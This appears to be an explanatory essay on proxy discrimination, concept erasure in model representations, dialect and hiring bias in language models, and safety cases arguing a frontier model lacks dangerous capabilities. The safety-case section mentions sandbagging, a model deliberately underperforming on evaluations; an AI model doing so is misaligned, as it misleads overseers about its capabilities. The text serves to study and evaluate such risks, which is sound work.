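Pr(majority right) = Σ C(25, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(25−k), summed from k = 13 to 25, ≈ 0.98

Deleting items does surprisingly little.

| Items left | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 25 | 98% |
| 21 | 97% |
| 11 | 92% |
| 5 | 84% |
| 1 | 70% |

This calculation assumes that the items are conditionally independent, meaning that among people in the same group, knowing one item doesn't help predict the others. Real data rarely meet this assumption. Postcode, school district and nearest bank branch, for example, all depend largely on where someone lives. Items that repeat the same fact don't make the vote more accurate. If the 25 items are five independent facts, each recorded five times, the vote is right only 84% of the time. If they are all copies of one fact, it is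 right 70% of the time.

When items overlap, the vote is less accurate, but deleting some of them can be even less effective. If a fact appears in five columns, deleting four of them removes no information. Items can also reveal more together than they would as independent votes, as in the earlier example of age and a school that once admitted only boys.

When the group is small, even a vote with 98% accuracy can be wrong about a large share of the people it assigns to the group. If 50 of 1,000 applicants are members, the vote correctly identifies about 49 of them but also wrongly includes about 17 of the other 950. About a quarter of the people it assigns to the group are therefore not members, and they may get worse terms too.

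### Why training finds the combination

A model can learn to sort applicants by group without being told to. Suppose one group defaults at a rate of 12% and the other at 6%, the groups are equal in size, and the 25 items have no other connection with default. Applicants for whom a given item points to the first group then default at 10.2%, and the rest at 7.8%. A fitting procedure given only the items and the outcomes will put a little weight on each item because each slightly improves the predictions, and the weights added together sort applicants by group.

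The general reason is a rule of probability. With S as the trait, P as the remaining data and T as the target, the best possible prediction from P alone is

Pr(T | P) = Σ Pr(T | P, S = s) × Pr(S = s | P), summed over the groups s

The last term is the probability that someone with these data belongs to group s. A model doesn't have to calculate it separately, but the closer its predictions are to the best possible ones, the more they look as if it had. In the example, the true gap in risk between the groups is 6 percentage points. The best model without S still predicts an average gap of about 5.7 points when it has all 25 items, but only about 1 point when it has one item.

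If the trait adds nothing once the other data are known, Pr(T | P, S = s) is the same for every group, and how well P reveals S doesn't matter. For example, if savings and income fully explained who defaults, a lender's model would gain no accuracy by combining clues about race. Its decisions could still differ by race, because savings and income do. A small data set can also hide weak clues. With 300 past loans, chance alone would often produce a gap as large as the 2.4 points each item contributes here.

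On the other hand, a protected trait becomes very useful for prediction if the target records prejudiced decisions. To predict accurately whom a company's managers would have hired, a model has to reproduce their preferences.

### Two studies of mortgages

In *The Input Fallacy*, Gillis (2022) argues that rules about inputs don't work for machine learning, using a simulated lender and a detailed set of mortgage applications collected by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston. In a set of slides, *Fairness in Algorithmic Credit Pricing*, Gillis (2023) describes fitting a model to 2,000 past customers and inspecting its predictions for 2,000 new ones. She concludes that excluding race is ineffective because other inputs are so closely correlated with race that nobody can rule out that the model uses it.

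She also argues that exclusion can make disparities larger. The same input can predict different outcomes for different groups. Some poor communities borrow mainly from fringe lenders, who don't report to credit agencies, so reliable borrowers there may have very thin credit files. Suppose that 6% of Black borrowers with thin files default, that 12% of white borrowers with thin files do, and that the two groups are the same size. Unless race is an input, a model will tend to give everyone with a thin file a risk of 9%, which would lead the lender to overcharge the Black borrowers.

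An important weakness of the simulation is that the mortgage data don't show who defaulted. Gillis instead fitted a model of which applications lenders had rejected and scaled the results to match published default rates. If those lenders were prejudiced, the simulated defaults reflect some of that prejudice, and race will appear more useful for predicting default than it is. The study is therefore better evidence of how excluding race can fail than of how much it fails in the real market.

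Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022), in *Predictably Unequal*, use traditional and machine-learning models to predict default on US mortgages. They find that Black and Hispanic borrowers are less likely than others to gain from machine learning. This could be because the machine-learning models infer race from other data, or because their greater flexibility lets them describe more exactly how permitted factors relate to default. In a summary for the economics site VoxEU, the researchers report that flexibility is the main source of the unequal effects.

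For example, suppose default risk jumps among people with almost no savings. A traditional formula that fits a straight line to the data will smooth out the jump, but a flexible model will capture it, and the lender will charge those people more. If Black borrowers are more likely to have almost no savings, they will be worse off on average under the flexible model, even though it hasn't inferred anyone's race.

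This qualifies the point about redundant encoding. Mortgage files contain a lot of direct evidence about ability to pay, which may leave little for race to add. But this doesn't help the case for unawareness much, since deleting race does nothing about a disparity that arises without it. Greater accuracy would probably lead to more approvals in every group, but average prices could rise for Black and Hispanic borrowers.

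### The audiences that Facebook rebuilt

In March 2018 the National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued Facebook over housing advertisements. One of Facebook's tools, Lookalike Audiences, takes a list of people from an advertiser, such as its existing customers, and finds other users who resemble them. When the parties settled a year later, Facebook agreed to build a version for housing, credit and job advertisements that ignores age, gender, relationship status, religious views, political views, school, postcode and the "interested in" field. This version, Special Ad Audiences, could still use country, region, profession, field of study and online behaviour.

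Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) compared the two tools in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*. They took lists of 10,000 people from public voter records, had each tool build an audience from each list, and showed the same advertisement for Google's search engine to both audiences.

| List uploaded | Ordinary tool | Tool without the demographic fields |
|---|---|---|
| All women | 96.1% of viewers were women | 91.2% |
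| All men | Over 99% were men | Over 95% |

The results for age were similar. When the lists were made up of people aged 18 to 24, the viewers' average age was about 22 with both tools.

Race was harder to study because Facebook doesn't report viewers' race. Sapiezynski and colleagues estimated how many people from two large lists of North Carolina voters, one Black and one white, were in each audience. When the new tool started from Black voters, its audience included 62.3% of the Black list that Facebook could reach and 12.3% of the white list, compared with 61.0% and 16.0% for the old tool. The gap in this run was slightly wider without the demographic fields, but over 20 repetitions with different voters the new tool was slightly less skewed. These results are only suggestive, since most people in the audiences were on neither list. The settlement's list of fields also doesn't include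 race, so this part of the experiment tests the removal of proxies such as postcode.

A list of only women is an extreme test, because sex is then the most useful predictor of who belongs on it. Sapiezynski and colleagues ran a more realistic experiment that imitated an employer looking for people like its current staff. They uploaded made-up Facebook company email addresses, about 11,000 of which matched real accounts, and showed a job ad to the audience the tool built from them. Men made up 88% of the ad's viewers, compared with 54% for an audience built from random Americans. The researchers don't believe that Facebook broke the settlement or built the tool incorrectly.

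### Race in medical images

Radiologists generally believe they cannot tell a patient's race from a scan. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained models to do it in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen member of a group higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The models reached 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans, and 0.81 on mammograms.

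The obvious explanations don't account for this. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, diagnoses with at most 0.61, and a model that combined age, sex, disease and body build with only about 0.65. The information is also spread across the image. In most cases models did almost as well with a ninth of the X-ray as with the whole, and they still did better than chance on images reduced to 4 by 4 pixels, so an engineer who wanted to remove race from an X-ray wouldn't know what to blank out. This is close to a literal version of the hologram that Dwork and colleagues described.

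The experiment shows what Weerts and colleagues call proxy capacity, but not proxy use. Gichoya and colleagues trained their models to detect race, whereas a diagnostic model is trained to detect disease and may not use race to do so. They do cite earlier work in which diagnostic models given only chest X-rays wrongly classified Black patients as healthy more often than white patients. Use of race could explain this difference, but so could other factors.

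A model's ability to predict a protected trait also varies with the kind of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that models could accurately predict age and sex, but not race, from ultrasound videos of the heart. The success they did have with race seemed to come from other characteristics known to differ between racial groups in large samples.

### Dialect and language models

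A developer cannot delete race from a language model's input the way a lender deletes a column of data. Developers have instead trained models not to express racist views. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues tested whether this training also changed how models judge people whose race isn't mentioned.

Researchers gave 12 models short texts in African American English and in standard American English, including 2,019 tweets paired with standard translations, and measured how likely each model was to describe the writer with words such as "intelligent" or "lazy". The newer models described African Americans favourably when asked about them directly, but when given only the dialect, they produced associations more negative than any recorded in studies of Americans since the 1930s. Texts in Appalachian English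 and texts with random errors didn't produce the same pattern, so a general bias against non-standard writing doesn't explain it.

Dialect also affected decisions in invented court cases. When a model had to convict or acquit a defendant based only on a tweet, it convicted 68.7% of the time if the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% if it was in standard English. For first-degree murder, it chose death over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. These figures show that dialect influenced the decisions, but because no court works like this, they don't measure how large the effect would be in a real trial.

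Hofmann and colleagues also compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which had additional training on human feedback. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the words the models associated with African Americans when the group was named rose from 0.22 to 1.05. For the dialect, it went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change small enough to be due to chance. The training had suppressed open prejudice without measurably changing the model's associations with the dialect, a proxy for race. Larger models showed less open prejudice than smaller ones but more hidden prejudice.

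Those models are old, but the problem persists in later ones. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had models from Meta, DeepSeek and OpenAI rate the same pairs of tweets on 12 traits. The bias against African American English was larger when a model saw both versions together, which is closer to how an employer ranks candidates. Naming the dialect made the bias worse. Kondapally and colleagues say this contradicts the earlier findings, but Hofmann and colleagues had named the people, not the dialect, so both results could be right. Further training to score both versions equally reduced the bias on some traits when the model saw one tweet at a time, but not consistently when it saw both.

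Another study, *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026), found much weaker effects when it tested ten open-weight models on judgments about tenants, neighbours and roommates. African American English and Nigerian Pidgin both made negative words more likely on average, but the effects were only modestly larger than those of trivial differences, such as whether someone likes red or blue. For Pidgin, opposite words such as "loud" and "quiet" sometimes both became more likely, which looks more like confusion than prejudice. The study measured word probabilities rather than decisions.

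### Anonymised résumés

In recent work, the closest parallel to the 25 weak clues is a test of hiring in Singapore. For *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 neutral résumés with an AI model's help and made 4,000 variants without names. The variants of each résumé had identical qualifications and differed only in the languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies listed at the end. Eighteen language models then predicted the candidates' gender and ethnicity. Their F1 scores, which measure accuracy from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.911 to 0.980 for gender and from 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity.

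For one model, Gemini 3 Flash, Tan and colleagues revealed the clues one kind at a time:

| Information on the résumé | F1 for gender |
|---|---|
| Languages only | 0.474 |
| Activities added | 0.774 |
| Volunteering added | 0.861 |
| Hobbies added | 0.980 |

Ethnicity was different, because languages alone were almost enough to identify it. Deleting the languages might not hide it, because some other entries, such as volunteering at a mosque, also point to it.

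When choosing whom to hire, the models most often ranked résumés with markers of Chinese men first and tended to rank those with Indian and Malay markers lowest. Asking a model to explain its choice slightly increased the average disparity. The résumés differed only in their markers, so the markers must have caused the gaps, though not necessarily by revealing ethnicity or gender. Membership in a robotics club, for example, may suggest useful skills as well as that the applicant is male. But when the résumés differed only in the languages listed, and no job required a particular language, the Chinese version still won most often in all four models tested. Tan and colleagues deliberately chose stereotypical markers, so the results show what models can pick up, not how much discrimination real applicants face.

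### What survives of unawareness

The best practical argument for unawareness is that it is easy to check. An auditor can see whether Facebook's tool receives the gender field, and doesn't have to decide how many women an audience should contain. To check a rule about outcomes, the auditor would have to decide that and would also need data on people's sex or race.

Leaving out the trait also prevents the simplest kind of deliberate discrimination. A manager who wants to turn away Black applicants can't give race a negative weight and has to find a proxy instead, which takes effort and may leave evidence. Even without bad intent, deletion can reduce how much a model relies on the trait. A Manhattan Institute (2026) study found that language models slightly favoured women for promotions, university places and loans, and that removing the gender field reduced the preference but didn't eliminate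 it, probably because the names remained. How much deletion helps depends on the remaining data. It may work well for a short paper form, but probably not for a year of browsing history.

The third argument is about principle. If a model never receives race, two applicants whose other data are identical get the same score. A model that corrects for thin credit files by race breaks that rule, even if its predictions are fairer on average. Someone who thinks institutions should never classify people by race can therefore accept Gillis's evidence and still reject race-aware models. But that person would find it harder to accept a model whose scores sort people by race 98% of the time, since the objection to racial classification doesn't obviously depend on which data are used.

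Leaving the protected trait out of a model's inputs is good evidence that the decision-maker didn't use the trait openly, but almost no evidence of how the decisions affect different groups. Some scholars would still focus on the inputs but examine them more strictly. *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts*, for example, proposes a statistical test for inputs based on employment law. Gillis would put more weight on testing the outcomes. A lender can test outcomes without putting race in the model by keeping the data on race in a separate file that only its auditors use.

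## Can the proxies be removed as well?

A lender that deletes race from its data but finds that its scores still correlate with race may try deleting the proxies too. That can work if there are only a few proxies and they aren't useful for much else. More ambitious methods keep the variables and try to remove only the information they carry about the protected trait, but nearly all of these methods need data on the trait.

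### Dropping correlated variables

Deletion works best when one item carries most of the information. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that language models favoured women when screening candidates in a Japanese corporate setting, and that removing the candidate's name eliminated nearly all of the effect. Telling the models to disregard gender didn't reduce the effect in any of the five models tested.

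Software can also search for the items to delete. *Addressing Bias in LLMs* (2025) used data with a built-in gender bias to train two tools that score biographies. It then identified the gendered words that most affected the scores, deleted them and retrained the tools. The distance between men's and women's score distributions, measured by KL divergence (0 means identical), fell from over 0.3 to 0.027 for one tool and 0.017 for the other.

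Removing proxies is harder when they are numerous or unexpected. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* notes that obvious proxies such as postcode and income may be less correlated with race than someone's online purchases. A variable that reveals a protected trait may also be a good predictor in its own right.

Suppose a lender knows only whether each applicant missed a payment last year. The applicants fall into two groups of equal size, and 60% of group A missed a payment, compared with 20% of group B. The base risk of default is 4%. A missed payment adds 6 percentage points, and belonging to group A adds 4, perhaps because its members have smaller savings, which the lender doesn't record.

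A model that isn't given the group will estimate the risk at 13.0% for people who missed a payment and 5.3% for everyone else. The missed payment itself accounts for only 6 points of this 7.7-point gap. The other 1.7 points arise because someone who missed a payment is more likely to belong to group A. If the lender deletes missed payments from the data to remove those 1.7 points, it loses the 6 points as well, and everyone gets a score of 8.4%.

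### Averaging the trait out

The economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor proposed a less wasteful method in 2011. The lender includes the trait when it fits the model:

risk = a + b × (missed payment) + c × (group A)

With enough data, the regression finds a = 4, b = 6 and c = 4. When scoring new applicants, the lender keeps these weights but gives everyone the same value for the trait, its average in the population, which is 0.5 here:

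score = 4 + 6 × (missed payment) + 4 × 0.5

People who missed a payment now get 12% and everyone else gets 6%. The gap is 6 points, as it should be.

| Model | No missed payment | Missed payment | Gap between the groups' average scores | Variation in risk explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the trait | 4% (B), 8% (A) | 10% (B), 14% (A) | 6.4 points | 100% |
| Omits the trait | 5.3% | 13.0% | 3.1 points | 81% |
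| Averages the trait out | 6% | 12% | 2.4 points | 77% |
| Drops missed payments too | 8.4% | 8.4% | 0 | 0% |

In this example, averaging reduces explained variation by 4 percentage points compared with omitting only the trait, whereas dropping the proxy reduces it to zero. A real lender would lose less because it would have other variables to use, but some of those would be proxies too.

To do this, the lender has to know the trait of its past borrowers, but not that of new applicants. Without the past borrowers' trait, a regression can estimate only the combined gap of 7.7 points and can't divide it into 6 and 1.7. In the earlier formula for the best prediction, averaging replaces Pr(S = s | P), the model's implicit estimate of a person's group, with Pr(S = s), which is the same for everyone.

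The method doesn't work if a proxy is perfect, because the data then contain no one who has the proxy but not the trait, and the regression can't separate their effects. The method also doesn't help the reliable Black borrowers with thin credit files in the earlier example, because it still gives a thin file the same weight for everyone. Group A still gets worse scores on average, because its members did miss more payments. Whether that is acceptable depends on why they missed them.

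### Tracing causes

Causal methods try to answer that question by mapping how the trait affects the decision. Kilbertus and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, draw a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Someone then marks certain variables as "resolving", meaning that the trait may acceptably affect the decision through them. In university admissions, for example, women might apply more often to competitive departments. If choice of department is a resolving variable, a lower overall admission rate for women doesn't count as discrimination if it arises only through that choice.

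For proxies, they use an imagined intervention. A model doesn't discriminate through P if setting P by hand to any value would leave the distribution of its decisions unchanged:

Pr(decision | do(P = p)) = Pr(decision | do(P = p′)) for all p and p′

Deleting P isn't always enough to achieve this. Suppose that living in a certain district lowers people's income by $5,000, and a credit score rises by 2 points for every $1,000 of income. Residents' scores will be 10 points lower as a result, even if the model doesn't use the district as an input. To cancel the effect, the model has to use the district and add 10 points to the scores of people who live there.

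The results depend on whether the graph is correct. People who disagree about whether a district lowers incomes, or merely attracts people with low incomes, will draw different arrows and correct the score differently. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, do without a graph by treating any statistical association with the trait as suspect.

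### Finding proxies inside a model

Their method builds on *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017), which looks for proxies among a model's intermediate calculations as well as its inputs. In the paper's example, a bank approves applicants from mostly white postcodes if they seem keen on a loan, and applicants from mostly Black postcodes if they don't, because applicants who aren't keen probably won't take one. If half of each group is keen, both groups have the same approval rate. An audit of outcomes would find nothing wrong, even though the program sorted applicants by race in an intermediate step.

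An intermediate result P counts only if it has both capacity and use, in the terms that Weerts and colleagues adopted. Datta and colleagues measure capacity by the association between P and S:

1 − [H(P | S) + H(S | P)] / H(P, S)

where H is entropy, the amount of uncertainty in bits. The measure is 1 if each variable determines the other and 0 if they are independent. It has to work in both directions because a large file taken as a whole can predict almost any trait, so a one-way test would condemn nearly every model. For use, they measure influence, the chance that a person's decision would change if P took the value it has for someone else chosen at random.

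Once the search finds a proxy, a person decides whether its use is justified. If it isn't, a repair program replaces part of the model with a constant, choosing the change that reduces accuracy the least. In a test on the Adult census data, without gender as an input, the search flagged a question about relationship status at the top of a decision tree. The repair kept that question but replaced a later one about education, which made the relationship answer matter less.

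This search needs access to the model's code, and it can miss a crowd of weak proxies that matter only together. For linear regression, Yeom and colleagues solve the second problem by searching every partial version of the model's formula:

P = α₁β₁X₁ + … + αₙβₙXₙ, with each α between 0 and 1

Here the βs are the model's own weights. Association is the squared correlation between P and S, and influence is the variance of P divided by the variance of the model's output.

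One test used a model that predicted violent crime rates in 1,994 American communities from 90 inputs, none of which directly measured race. The input most closely tied to a community's racial make-up had an association of 0.73 with it, and a combination of 58 inputs reached 0.85. Because so many inputs overlapped, excusing any one of them made little difference.

The results were milder for an imitation of the Chicago police model that scored people's risk of involvement in a shooting. It had only eight inputs, and once the researchers exempted gang membership as a legitimate predictor, no remaining proxy for race had an association above 0.033. This result depends largely on the exemption, which is hard to defend if the police are quicker to record Black people as gang members.

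### Erasing the trait from a representation

Language models convert text into long lists of numbers, called representations or embeddings, and each number may reflect many things. Concept erasure changes these lists so that a chosen attribute can no longer be read from them.

Early work on word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, found a direction that separated words like "he" from words like "she" and removed it. Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* that this mostly hid the problem, because words with stereotyped associations still clustered by gender. For example, "nurse" might no longer be closer to "she" than to "he", but still be close to "receptionist". The procedure had removed each word's link to the explicitly gendered words but left the similarities among the stereotyped words.

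Iterative null-space projection is more thorough. Each round trains a linear classifier, which makes predictions from a weighted sum of the numbers, to recover the attribute, and then deletes the direction the classifier relied on. This can destroy a lot of useful information. When researchers used it to remove information about parts of speech from the language model BERT, 20 rounds removed 360 of the 768 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict parts of speech better than by guessing.

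LEACE, which Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues introduced in *LEACE* (2023), removed only 17 dimensions in the same test. It gives both groups the same average representation. A linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average representation, so both groups then get the same average score. Belrose and colleagues prove that equal average representations are necessary and sufficient to stop any linear classifier from predicting the attribute better than a constant guess, as measured by any convex loss function (a broad class that includes the usual ones).

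Among all linear edits that equalise the averages, LEACE makes the smallest change:

r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − μ)

LEACE subtracts the overall average μ from the representation x and rescales the result with W, so that all directions vary equally and independently. It then uses Q to pick out the part correlated with the attribute, reverses the rescaling with W⁺, and subtracts that part from x.

In a test on short biographies, erasing gender reduced accuracy at predicting people's professions from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between women and men in how often the classifier recognised their true profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But refitting the profession classifier to the erased data raised accuracy to 78.1% and the gap to 0.158. Women and men can have equal averages overall but different averages among nurses or among surgeons, and a new classifier can use those differences.

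### What the linear guarantee leaves out

Suppose that half of group A has the value −1 and half has 1, while everyone in group B has 0. Both averages are 0, so a linear classifier learns nothing, but squaring the number separates the groups perfectly. Neural networks can easily learn such rules. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied LEACE to photographs of faces, using 85 pairs of attributes and four image models. On the data used to fit the eraser, a linear classifier had an AUC of exactly 0.5, which is no better than guessing. On new photographs, a small neural network still recovered the erased attribute with an average AUC between 0.863 and 0.903, depending on the image model.

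He and colleagues also prove that even linear erasure conflicts with usefulness when the attribute is associated with the task. Their main example is a hospital that shares representations of chest X-rays so that others can detect collapsed lungs, but wants to hide whether a patient has had a chest tube, which treats the condition. About 88% of the images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without.

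A perfect diagnostic score, 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise, would average 0.88 for images with a tube and 0.11 for the others. LEACE requires those averages to be equal. Subtracting 0.77 from the score of every image with a tube can equalise them. A treated patient with a collapsed lung then scores 0.23 and an untreated one scores 1. This makes treated patients harder to diagnose, and anyone who knows that a patient has a collapsed lung can tell from the score whether they had a tube.

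In the experiment, LEACE reduced the AUC of a linear classifier for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731, while an attacker who knew the diagnosis could still detect tubes with an AUC of 0.771 among patients with the same diagnosis. He and colleagues therefore equalise the averages separately among patients with and without a collapsed lung. This raised the diagnostic AUC to 0.865 and left the attacker about as successful as before. The method also deliberately preserves whatever the diagnosis itself reveals about the tube. That seems right for a hospital, but a lender using the same method would preserve whatever loan default reveals about race.

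Erasers designed to resist neural networks have also failed to remove attributes fully. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, found that on fine-tuned BERT representations, the best earlier methods still let an attacker predict race or gender 12 to 14 percentage points better than chance. Their method, Obliviator, repeatedly adjusts the representation to reduce a measure of its dependence on the attribute. In theory, this measure reaches zero only when the two are independent. Obliviator reduced the accuracy of every attacker they tried to about chance.

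That is much stronger evidence than a linear test, but it still depends on which attackers they tried. Belrose and colleagues suspect that protecting against every possible attacker without damaging the representation would require detailed knowledge of how the data arose. In the worst case, the representation could contain the attribute in encrypted form. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) offers a theoretical guarantee against nonlinear attackers if the edited representation is independent of the attribute and the original can be reconstructed from the two together. A developer would still have to show that a trained model meets those conditions.

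### Race and gender in hiring models

The guarantees are even weaker inside a working language model, but the practical results can be good. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that instructions against bias worked in simple hiring tests but failed when the tests included realistic details, such as a description of the company or a requirement to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black over white candidates and women over men.

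They then edited the models' internal activations, the numbers passed from one layer to the next. At each layer they averaged the activations for texts about each group and took the difference, which gave a direction u after rescaling. They also found the midpoint b between the two averages along that direction. While the model read a résumé, they moved every activation v to the midpoint:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

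This reduced the differences to under 1% in most cases and under 2.5% in all of them. It also worked when the only clue to race was whether a candidate belonged to an alumni group at Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, or at Georgetown or Emory. The directions came from a separate set of artificial examples, so the edit wasn't just tailored to the test résumés. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by less than 0.5% for two of the model families and by 1 to 3.7% for Gemma-3.

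Equal interview rates show that any information about race left in the activations had little effect on these decisions, but not that all of it was removed. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that a closely related edit, which deletes a direction, is a special case of LEACE for suitably standardised data. An attacker with a neural network could presumably still recover some information about race. This may not matter much to an employer, because the purpose is fair decisions and nobody is trying to extract the applicant's race.

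Each trait also needs its own edit. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) found that language models favoured female and Black candidates but penalised disabled ones. It also found that alignment training (further training meant to make models behave as intended) had shifted the internal representation of disability towards lower odds of being hired. An employer that neutralised only race and gender could easily leave the disability penalty in place.

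### The price in information

Some of the cost of erasure is unavoidable. Let U be a useful variable, S the trait, and E whatever is left after perfect erasure, so that E and S are independent. Write I(U; S) for the information that U and S share, in bits. Then

I(E; U) ≤ I(E; U | S) ≤ H(U | S) = H(U) − I(U; S)

The first step holds because E contains no information about S, and the second because E can't contain more information about U than U itself does. Erasure therefore removes at least I(U; S), all the information that the useful variable shares with the trait. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives the same limit for a whole representation.

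| Useful variable | Information in it | Shared with the trait | Minimum loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, in the example above | 0.97 bits | 0.12 bits | 13% |
| North or south, in the earlier redlining example | 1 bit | 0.40 bits | 40% |
| A perfect proxy, with equal groups | 1 bit | 1 bit | 100% |

The actual loss can be much larger than the minimum. A lender that has only the record of missed payments can't keep 87% of it. Any signal that is computed from that record alone and varies with it will differ between the groups, which is why the last model in the first table explains nothing. To do better, the eraser needs each person's group or other data from which to infer it.

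A method that uses each applicant's group could, for example, replace their income with its rank within that group. The rank is independent of the group and preserves the order of incomes inside it. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* shows that a mapping of this kind reaches the theoretical limit when the groups' distributions have the same shape. But it treats two people with the same income differently because of their group. In 1991, Congress banned adjusting employment-test scores by race.

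Removing proxies reduces predictive performance only slightly when the trait and the useful variable are weakly associated. In the photographs that He and colleagues studied, the loss in AUC from comparing people across groups averaged at most 0.014 over all pairs, but 0.031 to 0.039 among the third of pairs with the strongest association. The loss is also small when the target doesn't depend on what the trait and the variable share, as with postcode if savings and income already explain who defaults.

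Some of the apparent loss from erasure comes from the model or the data. Akbari and colleagues found that erasing gender from biographies reduced accuracy less with representations from a newer DeepSeek model than with BERT's, apparently because the newer model keeps gender and profession more separate. The loss was smaller still when the erasure method used the profession labels to preserve information about profession. Erasing race removed more information about mood from a skewed sample, in which 80% of the happy messages were in African American English and 80% of the sad ones were in standard English, than from a balanced one.

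## What does a safety case claim when it says a capability is absent?

A lender can check how well it has erased information about race by trying to predict race from what remains. An AI developer can't check as directly that a model lacks a dangerous capability, because asking it to help build a real weapon would be dangerous. The developer has to run safer tests and argue from the results. A safety case sets out that argument in full, so reviewers can see what they would have to believe to accept that the capability is absent.

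### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objective defines "safe enough", the arguments break the objective into smaller claims, the evidence supports those claims, and the scope states the conditions under which the case holds. The burden of proof is on the developer, since reviewers assume the system is unsafe until convinced otherwise.

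One example safety case covers an imaginary model that anyone with a free account can use online. The case aims to show that the yearly chance of the model causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths stays below one in ten million. It allows for a year of improvements to prompts and supporting software, and for further training with more than a tenth of the original computing power. Beyond that, the developer has to write a new case.

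Buhl and colleagues insist that a safety case must be about outcomes, not the process a developer followed. "We removed documents about weapons from the training data" describes a process. It can be evidence, but the developer still needs an argument connecting it to what the model can't do.

Safety cases come from industries such as energy and transport, where accidents between the 1960s and 1980s led people to doubt that following design rules was enough. Critics say safety cases can create false assurance. After the crash of a British Nimrod military aircraft, an inquiry proposed "risk cases", which focus on how a system could fail. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) recommends that outside experts write a risk case for each AI system, so that evaluators hear both sides.

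### The inability argument, premise by premise

Clymer and colleagues explain the possible arguments by asking why a robber won't steal a diamond. The robber might be an infant (inability), be in jail (control) or simply not steal (trustworthiness), or the head of the security firm might vouch for the diamond's safety (deference). An inability argument is the most ambitious about capability, since it has to hold even if anyone can download the model and strip away its restrictions. It has six premises:

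1. A red team, meaning experts who play the part of attackers, has worked out how users or the AI system itself could cause the harm if nothing restricted the system.
2. The red team has designed proxy tasks, which are safer tests chosen so that a system that fails them could not carry out those plans.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after training to do them.
4. That training reliably brings out whatever relevant ability the system has.
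5. The system will keep failing as it learns, or as people modify it, during the period that the case covers.
6. The red team is good enough at finding ways to cause harm, compared with real attackers and with the system itself.

The third premise is needed because a model can have abilities it doesn't show. A different prompt may produce a much better answer, and a more advanced system might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. The red team therefore performs the proxy tasks itself, records how, and trains the model further on the recordings, which is called fine-tuning. Clymer and colleagues consider this the best available method. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, gives weaker evidence of inability when it fails, because the method doesn't directly encourage a model to explore intelligently.

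The fourth premise is weaker. The model may be able to do the task in a way the red team didn't demonstrate, or the demonstrations may be too few or too similar. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that researchers don't have a good understanding of when the method works.

For the fifth premise, they imagine a model that can't develop a biological weapon but then trains on hundreds of conversations with biology professors and infers steps it didn't know. This is reconstruction from benign knowledge, though they don't call it that. For the sixth, they concede that a red team will always miss something, so they recommend a margin of safety. If a model also fails much easier versions of the task, a trick the red team missed is less likely to make it dangerous.

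All six premises have to be true. If each independently has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all six are true is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. The chance of a catastrophe is lower than the remaining 26%, because a model can be harmless even if the argument that it is harmless is faulty. But to get the overall risk below 0.1%, an example threshold that Clymer and colleagues use, the chance of a catastrophe when the argument fails would have to be below about 0.4%.

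### A template for cyberattacks

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works out an inability argument for cyberattacks. The argument uses two kinds of step. Decomposition splits a broad claim into parts, such as one claim for each type of attack. Substitution replaces an untestable claim with a similar testable one.

They begin with the easiest harmful attacks, reasoning that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. One of their claims is that the model can't raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. They replace this claim with one about capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to find a piece of text hidden in a target system. The developer sets the pass mark by measuring how non-experts and apprentices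 perform with only an internet search to help.

Each step depends on further claims, such as that the challenges resemble real attacks. Goemans and colleagues also list "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might fail despite the evidence:

- Evaluators may have a commercial incentive to choose tasks that the model does badly on.
- Scores on separate tasks may not reflect what the skills achieve in combination.
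- A hostile state may have a private collection of software weaknesses to train the model on, which the evaluators lack.

Nobody can test for kinds of attack that don't exist yet, so for those the template relies on monitoring the model after release and taking it offline if necessary. Goemans and colleagues note that this doesn't work well for a model people have already downloaded.

### Never strong enough, or taken out

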